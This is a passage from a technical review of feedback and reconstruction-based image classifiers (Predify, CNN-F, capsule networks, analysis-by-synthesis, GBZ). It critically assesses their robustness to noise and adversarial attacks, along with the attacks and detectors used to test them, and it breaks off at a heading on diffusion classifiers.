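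Predify's reconstruction goal was partly a reaction to an earlier network. In 2018, Haiguang Wen and others published a predictive coding network for object recognition. They trained all its weights, including the feedback weights, solely for correct classification at the last iteration. The Toulouse group re-ran the published code on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network's accuracy stayed near chance until the last few iterations, and its total reconstruction error grew exponentially instead of shrinking. Its reported advantage over a plain network also depended on a weak baseline. Small changes to the learning rate raised the plain network's accuracy from about 60% to 70%, and with an added normalisation step it averaged 72%, the same as the feedback network.

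### The update rule

Each iteration updates the blocks from the bottom up. The new activity of block n is

eₙ(t+1) = β·Fₙ(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λ·dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ)·eₙ(t) − α·∇εₙ₋₁(t)

where t counts iterations and the four terms are:

- The forward drive, Fₙ(eₙ₋₁), is what the block's original layers compute from the block below, which has just received its own update.
- The feedback, dₙ, is the reconstruction of this block's activity that the block above produced in the previous iteration.
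- The memory term keeps part of the block's old activity, eₙ(t).
- The error correction uses εₙ₋₁, the error this block makes when it rebuilds the block below. Its gradient ∇εₙ₋₁ gives the direction in which the block's activity would have to change to make that error larger, and the rule takes a small step the other way.

The image itself, e₀, stays fixed. In their first experiments the group set β (forward drive) to 0.8, λ (feedback) to 0.1 and α (error gradient) to 0.01 for every block, which leaves 0.1 for memory (the unit's old value). A unit with a forward drive of 1.2, feedback of 0.6, an old value of 1.0 and an error gradient of 2 then has a new value of 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.96 + 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 1.10. With the package's defaults of 0.3 for the forward drive, 0.3 for feedback, 0.4 for memory and 0.01 for the error gradient, the same unit would end at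 0.92.

The reconstruction error is an average over every value in the block below, so each unit has only a tiny effect on it, and the error gradient must be rescaled to have any effect. Predify multiplies the gradient by K/√C, where K is the number of values in the block below and C is the number that a single unit helps to reconstruct. For the second block of VGG16, K is 64 × 224 × 224 and C is 64 × 10 × 10, so the factor is about 40,000.

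These settings limit how much feedback can change the network's activity. In the lowest block the forward drive never changes, because the image doesn't. If the drive is f and the feedback settles at d, the block's activity settles at (8f + d)/9, ignoring the small error term. However long the network iterates, eight ninths of that activity still comes directly from the image, including anything an attacker has added to it. With the package's defaults, the image and the feedback would each contribute half. Higher blocks receive a slightly corrected input as well as their own feedback, so small corrections can add up. CNN-F has no such limit, since each step moves the features further towards the reconstruction and nothing moves them back.

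The same arithmetic affects what a reconstructed image can explain. The lowest block's feedback layer produces the image, and the higher blocks influence that block only through a chain of reconstructions. If each link passes on about a ninth, the top block of VGG16 contributes roughly one part in 6,600 to the lowest block's activity. Unlike in CNN-F, the class scores contribute nothing, because the feedback starts from the last feature maps, below the layers that compute the scores. An image reconstructed by a Predify network therefore shows mainly what the early layers detected, and a wrong label would barely change it.

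### Gaussian noise and other corruptions

The group first added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the ImageNet validation images. The table gives accuracy before feedback and after 15 iterations.

| σ | VGG16, before | VGG16, after | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
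| 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.0 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

VGG16 gains between 1.5 and 3 points at each noise level and loses almost nothing on clean images. EfficientNetB0 gains more under heavy noise but loses about two points on clean images and more than one at σ = 0.5. Feedback helps it only where noise has already cut accuracy to about half. *Predify* describes both networks as improving steadily under noise, which is a little more favourable than these figures support.

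The reconstructions show the same tendency on a small scale. With σ = 1.0, the mean squared distance between VGG16's reconstruction and the clean image fell from 0.898 to 0.842 over 15 iterations (about 6%). For EfficientNetB0 it fell from 0.486 to 0.482 (less than 1%). The appendix labels these as distances to the noisy images, which would mean that the network was getting better at reproducing the noise, but the main text and its figure both refer to the clean images. A network can evidently gain several points of accuracy while its reconstructed image hardly changes, so the image is a poor way to judge what the iterations accomplish.

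Changes in the feature maps may be more informative. For every block, the group measured the correlation between the activity for a noisy image and the activity for the clean original. This correlation rose over the iterations in all blocks of both networks. They interpret this as movement towards the learned manifold, the set of activity patterns that ordinary images produce. But the correlation would also rise if iterating made the activity for all images more alike. The gains in accuracy count against that explanation where they occur, but EfficientNetB0's correlation rose at every noise level, including one at which its accuracy fell.

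ImageNet-C is a harder test, with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. With the fixed weights, both networks made fewer errors on four kinds of additive noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), but their mean corruption error, the benchmark's overall score, did not improve. The group then tuned β and λ for each block on a few thousand images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, which improved the overall score for both networks. The tuned values also improved a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already robust to these corruptions.

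This tuning minimised the classification loss averaged over four iterations, so the better ImageNet-C result depended on labels, even though the feedback weights were learned without them. But the search used only one kind of noise and adjusted only a few numbers, so the improvement across the 19 corruptions isn't simply a result of training on the test data. The chosen values are modest. In EfficientNetB0, the weight on feedback was 0.25 in one block and 0.11 or less in all the others, including three where it was 0.01 or zero.

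### The attacks

A network whose activity changes at every iteration may change its answer on a clean image. To keep such changes out of the results, the group chose, for each network, 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly at every iteration. The attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer. This target stayed the same for each photograph throughout.

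The group attacked both networks with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. They also attacked EfficientNetB0 with randomly started PGD and HopSkipJump. The PGD attack limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to any one pixel. HopSkipJump, which they ran on 100 images, needs the network's answers but not its gradients. They considered a wider range of attacks to require too much computation.

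For both networks, every attack's success rate tended to fall over the iterations, though the group report "some signs of reversals" at a few perturbation sizes. The effect is small. The full curves in the appendix move only slightly to the right, so an attacker needs a slightly larger perturbation to succeed. The main figure plots the change in success rate relative to the original network, at values of ε chosen near the steepest part of each curve, where a slight shift is easiest to see. The group write that their models "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses", which they attribute to using neither adversarial training nor weights tuned for each attack. CNN-F's best results on CIFAR-10 came from networks that had adversarial training as well as feedback.

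Some of the design choices make the feedback look better. Discarding images that the iterations get wrong also hides the drop of about two points that they cause in EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images. A targeted attack can fail while still making the network misclassify the image, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Repeated iterations can also cause gradient masking. HopSkipJump helps check for this because it uses no gradients, and it too became less successful. But with 100 images, each one changes the success rate by a full percentage point, which is too coarse to measure an effect of this size.

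### Feedback and error correction pull apart

The update rule has two terms that reduce the mismatch between a block and its reconstruction. The feedback term moves the lower block towards the upper block's reconstruction of it. The error-correction term changes the upper block so that its next reconstruction fits the lower block better. Rao and Ballard's theory requires both, and Alamia and colleagues, from the same Toulouse group, tested what each contributes.

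They started with the small three-layer network described earlier, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They froze its weights and optimised only the coefficients of the four terms, separately for each type and level of noise. The noise was either Gaussian or "salt and pepper", which turns some pixels black or white. As the noise grew, the optimised coefficients for feedback and error correction increased. This makes sense if a noisy image is less reliable than the higher layers' predictions. When they removed the feedback term and optimised the others again, the error-correction coefficient was twice as large as in the full network, but accuracy at high noise levels still fell, especially with Gaussian noise.

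Alamia and colleagues also compared feedback trained for reconstruction with feedback trained for classification. Reconstruction gave better accuracy under noise, and both versions did better than four plain networks, three of which had larger kernels, more feature maps or more layers to make up for the missing feedback weights. The result favours reconstruction, but the comparison has two gaps. First, the two versions differ in more than the purpose of their feedback, because the classification version had forward weights trained together with the feedback over ten iterations, while the reconstruction version had forward weights trained for a single pass. Second, the plain networks had seen only clean images, while the networks with feedback had coefficients chosen for the noise in the test. Other researchers have since trained feedback in recurrent networks without a reconstruction goal,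 which provides a further comparison.

For the attacks, they set the coefficients by hand and unrolled every network for ten iterations. They then used targeted PGD and BIM to measure the median change needed to fool each network.

| Terms in use | Resistance compared with the plain network |
|---|---|
| Forward drive, memory, feedback | Higher |
| Forward drive, error correction | About the same |
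| Forward drive, memory, feedback, error correction | Higher, but slightly lower than without error correction |

Alamia and colleagues suggest that prediction errors emphasise the attacker's change, which the feedback never learned to rebuild. The feedback term pulls the lower layers towards a reconstruction that lacks this change. The error-correction term instead adjusts the higher layer so that its reconstruction includes the change, which passes the change upwards. This complicates Huang and colleagues' argument for CNN-F's robustness. A mismatch between image and reconstruction can reveal the attack, but this helps only if the network then favours the reconstruction over the image.

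An engineer who followed the optimiser's choices under noise to defend against attacks would have been misled, because the optimiser put more weight on error correction as the noise grew, and error correction made the network slightly easier to attack. The comparison is rough, since the attacked networks used error-correction coefficients of 1 or 2, at least a hundred times the 0.01 in *Predify*, and a coefficient that small might do no measurable harm.

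The plain network is effectively shallower for a gradient-based attacker, even though all the networks were unrolled for ten iterations to keep their depth equal. Each of its iterations repeats the same forward pass, so the gradient needs to cross only one. The networks with error correction but no feedback are a better control, because their activity depends on earlier iterations, which makes their gradients more complicated. They were no harder to attack than the plain network. This is some evidence that the benefit of feedback doesn't come only from longer computation, though the study used only gradient-based attacks.

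### Deeper networks and the trouble with ResNets

In larger networks, the benefit depended heavily on tuning. Alamia and colleagues added feedback to ResNet18 and tested it on CIFAR-100 images with the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. They found a consistent but "marginal" gain when all five blocks shared the same coefficients. With separate coefficients for each block, the gain reached about 6% on average under the most severe corruption. EfficientNetB0, treated the same way, gained more than 20% under the heaviest Gaussian noise and more than 15% under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise. In both networks, the optimiser assigned most of the feedback to the lower blocks and almost none to the higher ones.

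These gains depend on knowing the kind and strength of the noise in advance, because each figure comes from its own set of coefficients. *Predify* reports that ResNets were difficult to work with and that success was mixed. The group could always make a ResNet more resistant to noise by tuning the coefficients for each noise type, but struggled to find one set that worked for all of them. They also had no general method for choosing where to divide a network into blocks, so they left the package's users to do this by trial and error. A camera in use is exposed to fog, blur and sensor noise unpredictably, so the practical benefit for a ResNet is smaller than the best figures suggest.

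The full title of the journal version, *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise* by Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues (2022), also includes "adversarial attacks", but the abstract presents only the results on noise. That emphasis is probably right, because there is much more evidence on noise than on attacks.

### Squares that are not there

A reviewer of CNN-F had suggested testing it on a Kanizsa triangle. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test on a small network with the same update rule as Predify. The test used the Kanizsa square, which has four discs with notches facing inwards. People usually see the illusory square as brighter than its surroundings, although the two are identical.

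The group first trained the forward and feedback weights of a three-layer network to reconstruct natural images from CIFAR-100. They then trained the network to distinguish real squares from sets of four discs facing in random directions. Sets with all four discs facing inwards appeared only in the test, which also included a control with all four facing outwards. The figures are the average probability the networks assigned to "square".

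| Picture | Plain network | Feedback network, first pass | Feedback network, 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real square | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Discs facing inwards (illusory square) | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.478 |
| Discs facing outwards | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| Discs facing in random directions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Two other plain networks, enlarged to have about as many weights as the feedback network, also stayed near zero. The illusion can't explain all of the rise to 0.478, because the outward-facing discs, in which people see no square, still reached 0.201. Iterating seems to push unfamiliar arrangements somewhat towards "square". But the inward-facing discs got more than twice the probability of the outward-facing ones.

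As a second test, Pang and colleagues compared brightness in the reconstructions just inside and just outside the edges where the square should be. The input had no difference on average, but the reconstruction had a difference of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction people report. This was 5 to 10 times larger than for the other arrangements of discs, but still faint, since a real square would have given 0.3 to 0.6. Both effects vanished when the group switched off feedback. They also vanished in a network that had learned to reconstruct only squares and discs, which treated inward and outward discs alike. The tendency to complete a contour therefore apparently came from training on natural images.

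As in the attacks, the error-correction term worked against the feedback. Strengthening this term weakened the illusion, because the invented edges are reconstruction errors. Pang and colleagues describe error correction as anchoring the network in the stimulus, while feedback can make it "hallucinate" what it has learned to predict. The same feedback that helps repair a damaged image can therefore add things that were never in it. An attacker who finds the right cues might get the network to complete an object that isn't there, though the study didn't test this.

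Pang and colleagues regard the brighter interior as a sign that the network sees the square. The reconstruction and the network's answer usually change together, so the reconstruction has some value as an explanation. But when the group turned error correction off, the illusory square in the reconstruction became much stronger while the probability of "square" hardly changed. Someone judging by the reconstruction would have wrongly concluded that the network had become more confident.

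They repeated the brightness test on a larger network, an 11-layer VGG with feedback trained as in Predify, which had not been trained on the squares or discs. The illusion also appeared in this network and depended on feedback, but it faded after some iterations, whereas in the small network it lasted for all 100. They suspect it faded because the large network's weights were never trained over several iterations. If so, this is a drawback of Predify's convenient training method, since the result depends on how many iterations one runs.

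### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to use the VGG16 version, mostly to study vision. In *Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics*, Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues (2025) used it to examine how feedback changes a network's explanations. They chose Grad-CAM heatmaps over the network's own reconstructions because, they argue, reconstructions don't show what in the image favours one class over another. This is a notable concession, since Choksi was also a first author of *Predify*.

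Choksi and colleagues measured how well each heatmap overlapped with a hand-made outline of the object, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. Across 2,000 images, the average started near 0.30, rose by at most about 0.01 during the first few iterations, and then fell. With strong noise, the improvement was larger, and settings with more feedback did better. Feedback therefore seems to help the network find the object again when noise has obscured it. However, the researchers computed the heatmaps for the correct class, not the class the network chose, so the heatmaps show where the evidence for the right answer lay even when the network answered wrongly. They call their results preliminary and acknowledge that the results depend on how far one trusts Grad-CAM.

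Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2026) used the network as a model of the brain in *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*. They compared its activity with electrical recordings from the scalps of 34 people who looked at 242 pictures. Half of the pictures showed objects that were partly hidden, deformed or incomplete, which people recognise much better than a plain network does. The network with feedback predicted the recordings better than plain VGG16 did, and more feedback gave larger gains. The improvement appeared in the first three blocks, while the last two gained little or got worse. For the difficult pictures, more iterations helped most with the recordings from about 0.2 seconds after the picture appeared, when feedback in the brain would have had time to act. Guo and colleagues describe the effects as moderate. A closer match to the brain does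 not show that the network resists attack, and neither they nor Choksi and colleagues attacked it.

*Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* (Khan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added feedback to networks with a different task, working out how to grasp an object. It varied how far back the feedback reached and how abstract its source was. Under noise, feedback of medium length that started at fairly early stages improved performance most reliably. This fits the Toulouse results, where the optimiser gave the lower blocks most of the feedback. These findings suggest that the connections furthest from the network's final answer help most with noise.

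## Networks that test a class by rebuilding the image from it

CNN-F and Predify use reconstructions to correct a network's activity, while several other systems use them to check its answer. These systems rebuild the image as if it belonged to a particular class, then measure how far the result is from the real input. They don't have to undo an attacker's change, as long as the reconstruction from the wrong class is a poor match for the input. That depends on how much of the reconstruction comes from the class and how much comes from details that any class could use, which was also the difficulty with the switches in CNN-F.

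### Capsule networks

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced this kind of capsule network in 2017. A capsule is a small group of units whose joint output is a vector. The top layer has one capsule for each class. The length of a class capsule's vector, between 0 and 1, represents the network's confidence that the class is present, and the direction describes properties of the object such as its pose. Lower capsules multiply their vectors by learned matrices to produce votes for each class. A procedure called routing then adds up the votes, gives more weight to those that agree with the total, and repeats this a few times.

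A separate network rebuilds the image from the top layer, using the vector of a single class with all the others set to zero. During training this is the correct class, and in use it is the class with the longest vector. In the original design the vector has 16 numbers, so it carries far less information than the 20,000 switches of CNN-F. But the classifier computes every class's vector from the image, so even a wrong class's vector can hold some of the image's details.

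Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, used this reconstruction to detect attacks. Their system flags an image if the distance between the image and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold without using adversarial examples, choosing a value that wrongly flags 5% of clean validation images. They compared a capsule network with two ordinary convolutional networks, one that rebuilds the image from the winning class's group of units and one that rebuilds it from the whole second-to-last layer. In their plots, all three networks detected some attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only the capsule network detected any on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers.

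*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) gave exact figures a year later. Its main measure is the undetected rate, the share of all attempted attacks that change the answer and escape the detector. The table shows this rate for untargeted white-box attacks, which succeed if they cause any wrong answer. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, measured over the whole image. R-PGD is designed to evade the detector.

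| Attack | MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.1) | SVHN (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, capsule network | 0% | 51% | 68% |
| Carlini-Wagner, capsule network | 19% | 68% | 94% |
| R-PGD, capsule network | 37.9% | 75.5% | 97.5% |
| R-PGD, convolutional network with class-based reconstruction | 87.7% | 86.0% | 99.5% |

The values of ε apply to PGD and R-PGD. The detector works well on handwritten digits but poorly on photographs, even against attacks not designed to evade it. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the distance measure, since two colour images can look alike even when their pixels differ greatly. Capsules don't always improve detection. Against ordinary PGD on Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional network with class-based reconstruction had an undetected rate of 24%, less than half that of the capsule network.

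The detector also responds to image damage that isn't meant to deceive it. On a version of MNIST with simulated fog, the capsule network misclassified 83.7% of the digits, compared with about 66% for the convolutional networks, but the detector caught all of these errors. If a system can pass doubtful images to a person, detecting errors may be more useful than a few extra percentage points of accuracy.

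### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

R-PGD alternates between two goals. If δ is the change to the image x, each round consists of these steps:

1. Move δ by c·β in the direction that increases the classification loss, then trim it to the limit ε.
2. Rebuild the image from the class that the network now predicts. Move δ by c·(1 − β) in the direction that reduces the distance between x + δ and this reconstruction, then trim it again.

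Here c is the step size and β sets the balance between the goals. Qin and colleagues tuned β for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible, so they made a serious attempt to break their own defence.

They conclude that the attack can escape detection but changes the answer much less often. This is true for targeted attacks on MNIST, where the success rate against the capsule network fell from 86% to 50.7%. It is hardly true elsewhere. The rate fell only from 55% to 53.7% for targeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST and stayed at about 99% for untargeted attacks on SVHN.

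A later attack by Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, further undermined the capsule network's advantage. They suspected that routing obscures the attacker's gradients, so their attack skips routing. It uses the average of the votes for each class as the class score and calculates gradients from that. On CIFAR-10, a capsule network without adversarial training had 17.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD, against zero for a comparable convolutional network, but only 4.8% under the vote attack. After adversarial training, the capsule network no longer had any advantage, with 43.7% accuracy under the vote attack compared with the convolutional network's 43.9% under PGD.

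Gu and colleagues then combined the vote attack with R-PGD and tested it on Fashion-MNIST. The capsule network's undetected rate rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. The convolutional network with class-based reconstruction had a rate of 81.2% in the same experiment, so the capsule network no longer had the lower rate. Gu and colleagues warn against concluding that capsule networks are robust and expect stronger attacks to lower the figures further.

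### When the altered image looks like the wrong class

An undetected attack doesn't necessarily mean the detector failed. To pass the detector, an image must resemble what the network expects of the wrong class, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to turn it into a picture of that class. Frosst and colleagues noticed that several house numbers altered to be classified as "0" did look like zeros. Qin and colleagues observed the same in randomly chosen examples, and found that attacks on the capsule network succeeded mostly between classes that look alike. Both groups judged by eye.

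They tested it on other people in a follow-up, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. The new system flags an image if it fails any of three checks:

- The reconstruction from the winning class must be close enough to the image, as before.
- No other class may produce a closer reconstruction.
- When the network classifies the reconstruction, it must give the same answer as for the image.

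The last check resembles the self-consistency that CNN-F is designed for, except that a disagreement leads to rejection instead of another iteration. The check needs its own training loss, because without one it wrongly flagged a third of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, labelled 1,500 SVHN images, five workers to each image. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255. The researchers made the black-box attacks on a separately trained copy of the network. Of the resulting images that fooled the classifier and escaped all three checks, people saw the attacker's target digit in 69.7%. For black-box attacks that fooled an ordinary convolutional network, the figure was 14.3%. These percentages apparently count only images on which all five workers agreed.

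The difference is large, but it doesn't show that the capsule network itself uses features more like those people use. Only the capsule network's images had passed a detector, and a detector that rejects poor likenesses of the predicted class would raise the percentage for any network. White-box attacks resembled the target less often than black-box ones, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images did not reliably look like the target. Still, the study raises a problem for robustness tests in general, because if a change of 16/255 per pixel can make people see a different digit, some of the "errors" that such tests count are correct answers.

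The combined system did better on CIFAR-10 than the earlier detectors Qin and colleagues compared it with. They designed an attack against all three checks and allowed changes of 8/255. At a false alarm rate of 5%, 28.9% of the attacks succeeded undetected, compared with about 98% for two detectors of other kinds under attacks designed for them. However, the attacks on the three systems differed, and the vote attack did not yet exist.

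### One generative model per class

A capsule network classifies an image and then rebuilds it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) reversed the order in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), rebuilds the image as a member of each class and picks the class that fits best. It uses Bayes' rule, p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y)·p(y), so the probability of a label y for an image x depends on how likely that class is to produce such an image. Such classifiers are called generative, while an ordinary network, which learns p(y|x) directly, is discriminative.

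ABS has ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), each trained on a single digit. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder G, which turns z back into an image. An attacker could fool the encoder like any other network, so ABS uses it only in training. To classify an image, it proceeds as follows:

1. For each class, generate images from 8,000 random values of z and keep the one closest to the input.
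2. Improve that z with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score the class by −‖G(z) − x‖²/(2σ²), minus a penalty for unusual values of z.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities. A small constant added to every class makes the probabilities nearly equal when no class fits well.

Because the score includes a distance, an attacker must move the image by some minimum amount to change the predicted class. Suppose the best "3" lies at distance 2 from the image and the best "8" at distance 5. Moving the image by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so, ignoring the penalty on z, the attacker must move it by at least 1.5 to make the "8" fit as well. Schott and colleagues calculated such a lower bound for each test image and obtained an average of 0.69. The bound holds only if the search finds the best fit for every class, which they considered a good approximation.

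They also attacked ABS with many methods. They scored each image by the attack that worked best on it, a stricter standard than the lowest average accuracy used for CNN-F. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under three kinds of limit on the change to an image. L∞ is the per-pixel limit ε used so far, L2 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 limits the number of changed pixels. One version of ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The adversarially trained network is that of Mądry and colleagues.

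| Limit | Plain network | Adversarially trained network | ABS | ABS with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L2 = 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| L∞ = 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| L0 = 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training helped mainly against the kind of change the network had trained on, and it made the network worse than a plain one when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. ABS was much better under two of the limits but nearly useless under the L∞ limit. This is because ABS relies on distance, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image by 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, over five times the L2 limit in the table. Rounding the pixels raised ABS's L∞ figure to 77%, but most of that comes from the rounding, since a plain network with the same step reached 64%. Rounding helps because MNIST pixels are almost all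 black or white, and a shift of 0.3 cannot push them past the midpoint.

The attacks that came closest to succeeding against ABS produced digits that looked to the researchers like mixtures of two classes. ABS also gave low confidence to meaningless noise, whereas the plain and adversarially trained networks could both be more than 90% confident that such an image was a "1". Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search makes exact gradients unavailable to attackers, which might give ABS an unfair advantage. They therefore included attacks that estimate gradients or do without them, as well as one designed for ABS. The ABS attack moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction from another class, but it was weaker than some of the general attacks.

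### Why photographs were harder

In a preliminary test, ABS classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. One obstacle is the number of candidate images the search must generate, which is 80,000 per picture with ten classes and would be eight million with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A more basic obstacle is that the score covers the entire image. In a photograph of a frog, most pixels may show leaves or water, so a model that rebuilds leaves slightly better can get the best score even if it rebuilds frogs worse. Qin and colleagues saw the same problem in capsule networks and called it misguided to rebuild a whole ImageNet picture from the encoding of one object.

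Better generative models only partly solve this problem. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) found that two of their VAE-based classifiers had less than 50% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. A much deeper generative model reached 72.4%, still far below an ordinary network. Li and colleagues therefore ran their first tests on photographs from only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs.

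To handle all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Li and colleagues had the generative model rebuild features instead of pixels. The features came from the ninth convolutional layer of a VGG16 network that classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and they already leave out much of what is irrelevant to the class. The hybrid classified about 90% of unattacked images correctly, and Li and colleagues reported that it resisted attacks far better than VGG16 alone. It was much less robust when it used features from a later layer. They also added detectors that reject an image if its likelihood is too low or its class probabilities are unusual.

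They also checked for gradient masking. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, their best classifier, GBZ, kept 79% accuracy under SPSA and about 30% under PGD. Attacks transferred from substitute networks were also weaker than PGD. They concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness, but did not claim that the robustness would hold against every attack.

### Which part of the score made the decision

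Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked GBZ as one of thirteen published defences. For each class k, the classifier's encoder takes the image together with k and produces several random values of z. One decoder rebuilds the image from z (or the VGG features, for CIFAR-10) and another predicts a label from it. The score for class k then combines four terms:

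score = −(reconstruction error) − (label error) + log p(z) − log q(z)

The label error measures how far the predicted label is from k. The last two terms compare how probable z is in general with the probability the encoder assigns it for this image and class.

Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms for the true class with those for the other classes and found that only the label error differed much. The reconstruction, which was supposed to make the classifier robust, therefore had almost no influence on its choice. This is probably because the encoder sees the image itself, so z can describe the image well under any proposed label. ABS avoids this by giving each class its own decoder, trained only on images of that class.

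Their attack therefore used ordinary PGD to increase the label error for the true class and ignored the rest of the score. They averaged over 100 samples of z instead of the usual ten so that the classifier's randomness would not hide the direction of the attack. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). Comparing PGD with SPSA had not revealed this weakness because both attacks had targeted the full score. The best detector caught only 20% of the new adversarial examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack did not yet try to evade it.

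For CIFAR-10, they then found a simpler way to fool the classifier and the detector together. They altered an image until its VGG features matched those of a clean image from another class. The generative model receives only the features, so everything it computes, including the statistics that the detector checks, looks normal for the wrong class. This attack succeeded every time. A generative model placed on top of a network can be used to check whether features are typical of a class, but not whether the image itself belongs to that class.

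Even without an attack, the classifier's random sampling also caused it to misclassify the same clean MNIST image 5–10% of the time, so someone could submit an image repeatedly until it failed. Using more samples would reduce these errors but slow the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues draw lessons from the thirteen defences about how to test such systems.

### A newer version with measures of interpretability

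*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) uses the design again, with a generative classifier that rebuilds both the image and the features that a pretrained VGG network extracts from it. Its two hidden variables represent an attacker's change (m) and everything else that shapes the image (z). Rebuilding the image as well as the features might make the classifier harder to fool by matching features alone, but only if the image terms affect its decision.

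The researchers trained the model on clean images with m set to zero. For classification, a separate encoder estimates m from the image. But their stated training objective has no term for that encoder, so it is unclear how it could have learned to recognise an attack.

The version with features from the ninth convolutional layer classified 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacks were FGSM and 30-step PGD, with ε from 0 to 0.2. FGSM lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Under PGD, accuracy was above 80% at ε = 0.05 and about 50% at ε = 0.1, while plain VGG16 fell below 20% before ε reached 0.05. On CIFAR-100, the model did less well under PGD but still better than the other networks tested. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, the paper gives only clean accuracy, which was 69.4% with features from a deeper layer and 47.3% with features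 from a shallower one.

It is hard to say how strong the attack was. Zhao and colleagues write that PGD used the L2 norm. If ε is an L2 distance on pixels from 0 to 1, then 0.1 is tiny, since shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.7. If ε is instead a limit per pixel, 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and the model would be more accurate under this larger limit than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was at 8/255. Such a large gain without adversarial training would be a reason to suspect gradient masking.

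The results for the comparison networks are a more direct reason for caution. One of these networks, GBZ with features from the ninth layer, again appears fairly robust in the 2024 tests, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced this kind of classifier to below 5% in 2020. The 2024 attacks therefore missed known weaknesses and could easily have missed similar ones in the new model. The paper does not cite the 2020 attack and reports no attack designed for the new system.

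Zhao and colleagues use three measures meant to capture interpretability, but two of them measure robustness. "Proximity" depends on how large a change an attack needs, with a larger change counted as better. "Speed" is the number of attack steps needed to bring accuracy down to 40%, with more steps counted as better. On CIFAR-10, under a repeated version of FGSM, GBZ's accuracy fell to 40% in five steps, while the new model's stayed above 40% for all 30. The correlation that Zhao and colleagues report between interpretability and robustness is therefore partly built into their definitions.

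The third measure, ROAR (remove and retrain), is more independent. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that assigns each pixel a share of the network's output, to find the most important 30% of pixels. They replaced these with an average colour, retrained the network and recorded how much its accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests that the method had identified pixels the network relies on.

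| Network | ROAR score |
|---|---|
| New model, shallower features | 0.741 |
| GBY (a generative relative of GBZ) | 0.557 |
| New model, deeper features | 0.539 |
| DBX (discriminative) | 0.496 |
| Plain VGG16 (discriminative) | 0.483 |
| GBZ (generative) | 0.428 |
| Deep CAMA (generative) | 0.246 |

The new model has the highest score, but the results don't support the paper's claim that discriminative networks consistently score lower than generative ones, since two generative networks, GBZ and Deep CAMA, have the lowest scores. The paper also doesn't compare these results with removing random pixels, so a high score could mean that the network performs badly when any pixels are missing or is hard to retrain, rather than that the explanation identified the important pixels. None of the three measures evaluates the model's reconstructions.

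### Diffusion classifiers

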